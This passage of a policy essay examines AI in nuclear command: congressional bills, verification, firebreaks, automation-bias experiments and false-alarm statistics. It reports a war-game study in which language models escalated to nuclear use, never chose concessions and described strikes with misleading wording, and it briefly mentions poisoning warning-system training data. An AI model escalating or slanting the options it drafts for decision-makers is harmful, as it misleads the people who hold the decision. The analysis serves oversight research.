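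| Choosing the path for a launch order | Allowed | People must control it | Allowed | Probably banned |
| Judging whether a warning is real | Allowed | People must control it | Allowed | Allowed |

The House took a lighter approach. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds more than a dozen AI provisions in the Senate's bill, while the House's would tell the Pentagon to review its own policies on autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting. If such a review produced a nuclear rule, the Pentagon could later change it on its own.

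The Senate bill would reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans, but it would also encourage the use of AI and the integration of nuclear and conventional forces around that decision. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the committee also asked for a briefing on making Air Force Global Strike Command a national center for "conventional-nuclear integration". If all of this became law, machines could do more of the work that comes before a launch.

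None of it had become law by early December. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its version, short of the 60 votes required. Committee staff began merging the two bills in September anyway, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which described enactment as still likely. The senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether President Trump would sign the result. On December 4, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that negotiators could release the final package within days. Until they did, outsiders couldn't tell whether the nuclear clause had survived. If the bill fails, the next Congress will have to start again in January.

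### What would make a rule hold

A president can abandon a policy statement without telling anyone, which is why Kimball calls "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. Section 1638 is harder to abandon because only Congress can repeal it, but it states a policy and doesn't prohibit any particular system. The Senate clause would be a prohibition that officials would have to obey, although a president might claim that Congress can't limit how the commander in chief runs the nuclear forces.

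A funding ban, which the 2023 bill proposed, has more force in one respect, because officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can face criminal charges, and members of Congress with clearances can look for the spending in secret budgets. But AI often has no separate budget line. It can be added in an update to software the Pentagon already pays for, and an auditor searching the accounts would find nothing new.

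The difference between a promise and a law now affects which military uses AI companies can refuse. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. A company that accepted this term would have no contractual ground to refuse a use that broke the 2022 promise but no statute, because that use would still be lawful. If a statute prohibited the use, the term would not cover it.

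Laws can be very hard to change. One requires the United States to keep at least 400 ICBMs deployed, and Representative John Garamendi has regularly tried to amend it. Salem (2026), in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*, reports that the House committee rejected his amendment again in June 2026, even though it asked the Pentagon to study alternatives and his supporters stressed that no missile would be removed. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could become equally hard to repeal, but the ICBM law's defenders include members whose states host missiles, and a ban on software has no such constituency.

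A treaty would bind governments to each other and would not lapse when a president left office, but governments can still withdraw from it or let it expire. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each time after six months' notice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in 2026. No treaty covers human control of nuclear weapons, and Kimball says the major nuclear states haven't even held sustained talks about how each puts the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

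### Whether easy promises change behavior

If the only governments that promise not to automate a nuclear launch are those that would never have done so, they will all keep the promise, but it will not have changed their behavior. The existing pledges on nuclear weapons look much like this. When McGuire suggested such a promise in 2021, Pentagon staff asked why anyone would do what it ruled out, and a year later the three Western nuclear powers described the policy as long-standing.

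Similarly, the Senate committee has so far banned a use of AI that the Pentagon says it doesn't want and allowed one that a recent STRATCOM commander asked for. The Republican majority accepted the launch ban into the first draft of the bill, which suggests that nobody was fighting for the right to automate a launch. The committee didn't adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI for nuclear targeting, which would have interfered with the faster preparation of strike options that STRATCOM wants. The committee may have had too little time, since she introduced her bill about a week before it finished.

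Supporters of the pledges can answer that a public promise makes it politically harder to change course. A president who automated launch after promising not to would face angry voters and allies, and China could accuse the United States of breaking its word. A promise also helps cautious officers inside a government, who can cite national policy when they object to a proposal, so that whoever proposed it has to explain why the policy should change. These effects could matter even if every government agrees with its pledge today, because a later government may not.

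The argument is strongest for an openly announced dead hand. A government that automates its nuclear launch to frighten a rival has to tell the rival, so it would be publicly breaking its promise of human control from the start. A state that wanted a dead hand only to ensure it could retaliate after an attack might keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

The risk of political damage does much less to restrain AI in warning or planning, because governments can make the change secretly and in small steps. Since 2022, the United States has dropped the nuclear sentence from its declaration and then used looser language in its treaty report, and neither step seems to have done it much political damage so far. Still, governments would have little reason to drop or narrow such sentences if the words had no effect at all. The words they remove may be better evidence of the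 options they want to keep than the promises they repeat.

### What another country could check

Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors or satellites can count. Kimball proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers, of which Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 and China about 550, including empty silos. He thinks countries could verify much of this from a distance. Satellites can't photograph the software that ranks strike options the way they can photograph silos.

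Inspectors inside a command center would have trouble too. They could compare a program with an earlier copy using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if the program does. Matching fingerprints would show that the software had stayed the same, without revealing its contents. But they wouldn't show what the software does, or that the computer runs that copy when the inspectors are away, since staff could install a different one in minutes.

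Spot checks would often miss forbidden AI. Suppose five of a country's 250 nuclear command systems contained it, and inspectors could examine 20 systems chosen at random. They would have a 34% chance of examining at least one of the five. If they recognized the AI only half the time, the chance of finding any would fall to about 19%. No nuclear state is likely to allow even this inspection, because a rival would learn where the state's command system is weakest.

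Exceptions that let other people order a launch have been just as hard to detect. A foreign inspector in 1960 could have confirmed that every launch procedure began with a human order and still not learned that Eisenhower had secretly authorized some commanders to give that order.

### Firebreaks

Some advocates therefore want to replace the general promise with specific barriers. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the "broad political principle" into operational safeguards. These "firebreaks," as Kimball calls them, would include a physical separation between warning algorithms and launch authority, and tripwires that block escalation until a person approves it, like those experts proposed to the NSCAI. He also wants to keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in advance planning and in wartime revisions.

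The electronic locks on American weapons are already a firebreak. New firebreaks would be most useful earlier in the process. For example, an officer might have to read a machine's assessment and enter the result by hand before it could reach the conference with the president. This would take some seconds, but it would give the officer a chance to ask what the sensors themselves showed.

A software tripwire can contain errors, and an attacker who controlled the system might disable it first. It could also block a valid order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A physical switch or a missing cable is more reliable and easier to inspect. Inspectors could see that a fiber link has a light source at only one end and confirm that no other cable runs between the two rooms. They could also watch an exercise and note which steps wait for a person. The ban on AI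 in targeting would be the hardest to check, since a list of targets looks the same whether a planner or a program chose it.

The first inspectors would probably have to come from the country being inspected. American reviewers with clearances could examine the wiring and test the barriers, as Congress required for the "failsafe" review it ordered in 2021. Gillibrand's bill would add records for auditors to examine. It would also require notice to Congress at least 15 days before the Pentagon first deployed a high-risk type of AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. These checks could make the American promise much more reliable, but Russia and China would still have to take the reviewers' word for it.

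Kimball proposes a more modest way to inform foreign governments than inspection. Nuclear states would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the measures they had taken against the risks. A state could lie or leave things out. But its reports would be on record and could be compared, so a government that dropped a phrase such as "all actions critical to" might have to explain why. Budget documents and testimony could expose some false claims, mostly in countries that publish such records.

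He also proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would reduce the demand for faster software and the danger from its mistakes, and other countries could check parts of the change more easily than they could check code. If the United States took the warheads off some of its ICBMs, for example, satellites would have a good chance of seeing the vehicles that carried the warheads away. But American law leaves little room for this because it prohibits lowering the ICBMs' alert level. The Senate bill that would ban AI from deciding on a launch would also reinforce that prohibition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

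## Whether a human decision still controls the outcome when AI shapes the evidence

Suppose software chooses which sensor reports an officer sees, ranks the possible explanations and summarizes its assessment, which the officer then has two minutes to approve. A human is in the loop, but the approval improves the result only if the officer rejects wrong assessments more often than right ones. An officer who approves everything adds only delay, and one who rejects a tenth of the assessments at random adds delay and new mistakes. To tell them apart, the officer usually needs some information that didn't pass through the same software.

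### What experiments on AI advice found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this kind of advice, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got a second opinion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

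People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so taking advice may have been sensible.

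Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They compared mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
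|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. Both groups probably underused the machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion, much less than the last row implies. Kahn and colleagues seem to have included trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to switch. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and Kahn and colleagues count 516.

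People do reject correct machine judgments, sometimes with terrible results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, and the crew overrode it. The opposite happened with American Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people, in which software errors combined with a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. A rule always to trust the machine, or always to distrust it, would have prevented only one of these two kinds of error.

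It isn't clear that training explains the cadets' better results. They study military uses of AI and scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, but neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who in the study would follow wrong advice. The cadets had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They were students identifying pictures with no lives at stake. The experiment also couldn't test whether people fail to act when software raises no alarm.

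Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, and outside the laboratory it often would be, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who trust software because someone has certified it are relying largely on the certifier's judgment. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people make more errors from trusting automation too much when it is consistently accurate. A certified nuclear warning program that had worked for years would encourage both kinds of trust.

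### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Identifying an aircraft is a much narrower job than advising a leader how to respond to an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the study that AI Frontiers answered, is relevant to the second job. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

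The widely cited 95% figure is a share of games, not decisions. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as threats and alerts, in 95% of games. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signaling rather than weapon use.

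Even the count of nuclear use may be slightly too high. It seems to include every action above a certain point on Payne's scale, and two of those actions only threaten cities. Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents pushed its choice to the top of the scale. In the third, Gemini chose full-scale war.

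Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and a dead hand could work without them. His results are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a model to assess a crisis or draft options.

The effect of deadlines should be the most worrying finding for that officer. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. Testers who had tried it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. A missile warning imposes a deadline, and it also makes people more likely to want help. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton, who expects extremely short timelines to give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

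Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. If a model with that tendency drafted options for a president, it might list the conciliatory ones last or leave them out. Its wording could also mislead. In one game, GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". A president who read that phrase in a summary could still refuse, but would be starting from the model's description of the choice.

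There are good reasons to doubt that the games resemble a real crisis:

- The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.
- The instructions pushed the same way. One scenario told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate".
- Deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so the other details of those scenarios may explain part of their effect.
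- No people played the same game for comparison, and people playing to win under those rules might have used nuclear weapons too.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are few and that newer models may behave differently, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2. But he also cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI players with nuclear weapons faced a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows whether the escalation comes from the model, the instructions or the design of the game, each of which would need a different remedy.

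The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The change under deadlines is more useful, because it shows that good behavior in one test may not carry over to another. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that war games using language models can expose failures in AI agents that influence decisions, but can't show that such an agent is safe to use.

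### Why most alarms would be false

Even excellent warning software would mostly raise false alarms if real attacks were rare enough. Bayes' rule shows why, by comparing how often an alarm would sound because of an attack with how often it would sound without one. If there are *r* attacks a year, the software detects a share *h* of them, and it raises *f* false alarms a year, then

share of alarms that are real = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*).

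Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.1% a year and the software detects 99% of attacks but raises one false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years it would raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

A second detector can change this greatly. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks and has a chance *c* of repeating a false alarm from the first. When both report an attack, the chance that the attack is real becomes *rh*² / (*rh*² + *fc*).

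| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | About 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |

If the detectors share even a tenth of their false alarms, most of the benefit disappears. Even an infrared satellite and a radar could share false alarms if the same program cleaned up both sets of data, or if engineers had trained two separate programs on the same simulated attacks.

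The officer who approves the warning is another detector in this sense. An officer who sees only the software's summary will repeat most of its false alarms. If officers accepted every real alarm and about 8% of false ones, the rate at which the cadets followed wrong advice, about 89% of the alarms they accepted would still be false. The cadets' rate may not apply to missile warning, and it could be too optimistic, because the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves.

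The rarity of attacks is a reason to doubt an alarm in peacetime, but a weaker one in a war. Suppose the chance of an attack during one very dangerous week were 1%. An alarm from the same software that week would have an 84% chance of being real, or 34% if jamming and unusual troop movements made false alarms ten times as common. Officers would judge how dangerous the week was partly from intelligence reports. If AI had helped write those reports too, Shanahan's worry about false confidence would apply.

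These figures also assume that errors are accidental. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that an attacker could poison the data used to train a warning system or plant a hidden weakness in its code. The attacker would time a false alarm for the worst moment and try to make every detector report it.

### What would keep the decision real

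*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes replacing the simple promise of a human in the loop with a limit on the risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. The method comes from nuclear power regulators, who list the ways an accident could begin and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails.

Suppose AI produced false data about an attack once every ten years, and the automatic checks missed one such error in 1,000. To stay within that limit, the people and procedures after those checks could fail at most once in 1,000 times. In the West Point study, participants failed about 80 to 180 times in 1,000 on a much easier task. A president and several officers would have more chances to catch a mistake than one person looking at a picture, but only if they had separate grounds for doubt. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that this method estimates human error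 poorly. It is still useful because it makes a government state how reliable it expects its officers to be. Five conditions would do the most to make officers that reliable.

Independent sensors matter most, and the Bayes example shows that even a small amount of sharing between them can greatly reduce their value. Data from at least one sensor should reach the warning officer without passing through the software that produces the combined picture.

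The officer must also be able to see the original data on request and know how to read it. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that encouraging people to verify outputs independently works best against automation bias, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A button that makes a language model explain its warning could therefore do more harm than good. Showing all the data at once would not help either. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A few direct readings chosen in advance, such as whether each radar is working and what it has detected, would be better.

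A person controls the outcome only if they can choose not to act. If time runs out before anyone approves, the process should stop, and every list of options for the president should include waiting. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that automation bias can take away that control even where the rules require approval. Officers also have to believe that they can reject a certified warning without ruining their careers.

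Officers need practice in doubting AI assessments. The memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. An exercise could include unannounced wrong assessments and record how often officers caught them and how often they rejected correct ones. To be 95% confident that officers miss fewer than one wrong assessment in 100, testers would need about 300 trials without a miss. For one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000, which 100 officers could complete with 30 trials each. That number is practical, but officers in an exercise know that no missiles are coming. The tests would also have to stay off the live warning system, as NORAD learned in 1979.

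Checking the evidence takes time, so the procedure has to reserve any minutes that software saves for this checking. In the shortest attacks, there may be no time to check anything.

### The reply that people alone are no better

Supporters of AI can object that this standard is unfair, because people also judge badly without machines when they have only minutes to decide. A president who hears a one-minute briefing from the STRATCOM commander already depends on what other people selected and summarized. The experiments support the objection. Cadets changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst as to an AI. In the nine-country survey, a well-trained human analyst changed more minds than an equally well-tested AI.

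So people defer to human advisers too, and the right comparison is between a warning team with the software and the same team without it. Neither the aircraft experiments nor Payne's games make that comparison. Human advisers have some advantages. A president can ask the commander what the radars showed, and officers at different posts may make different mistakes. The president could ask a language model the same question, but its answer might be as wrong as the original summary.

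AI might help most by giving people reasons to doubt an alarm, as with the software Agahi suggests for spotting faulty sensors. If such a program dismissed 90% of the false alarms in the Bayes example and 5% of the real ones, the share of remaining alarms that were real would rise from about 1% to 9%. A state with secure submarines could accept those wrong dismissals more easily than one with vulnerable forces. The program would have to use different data from the software that raised the alarm, or it would tend to miss the same mistakes.
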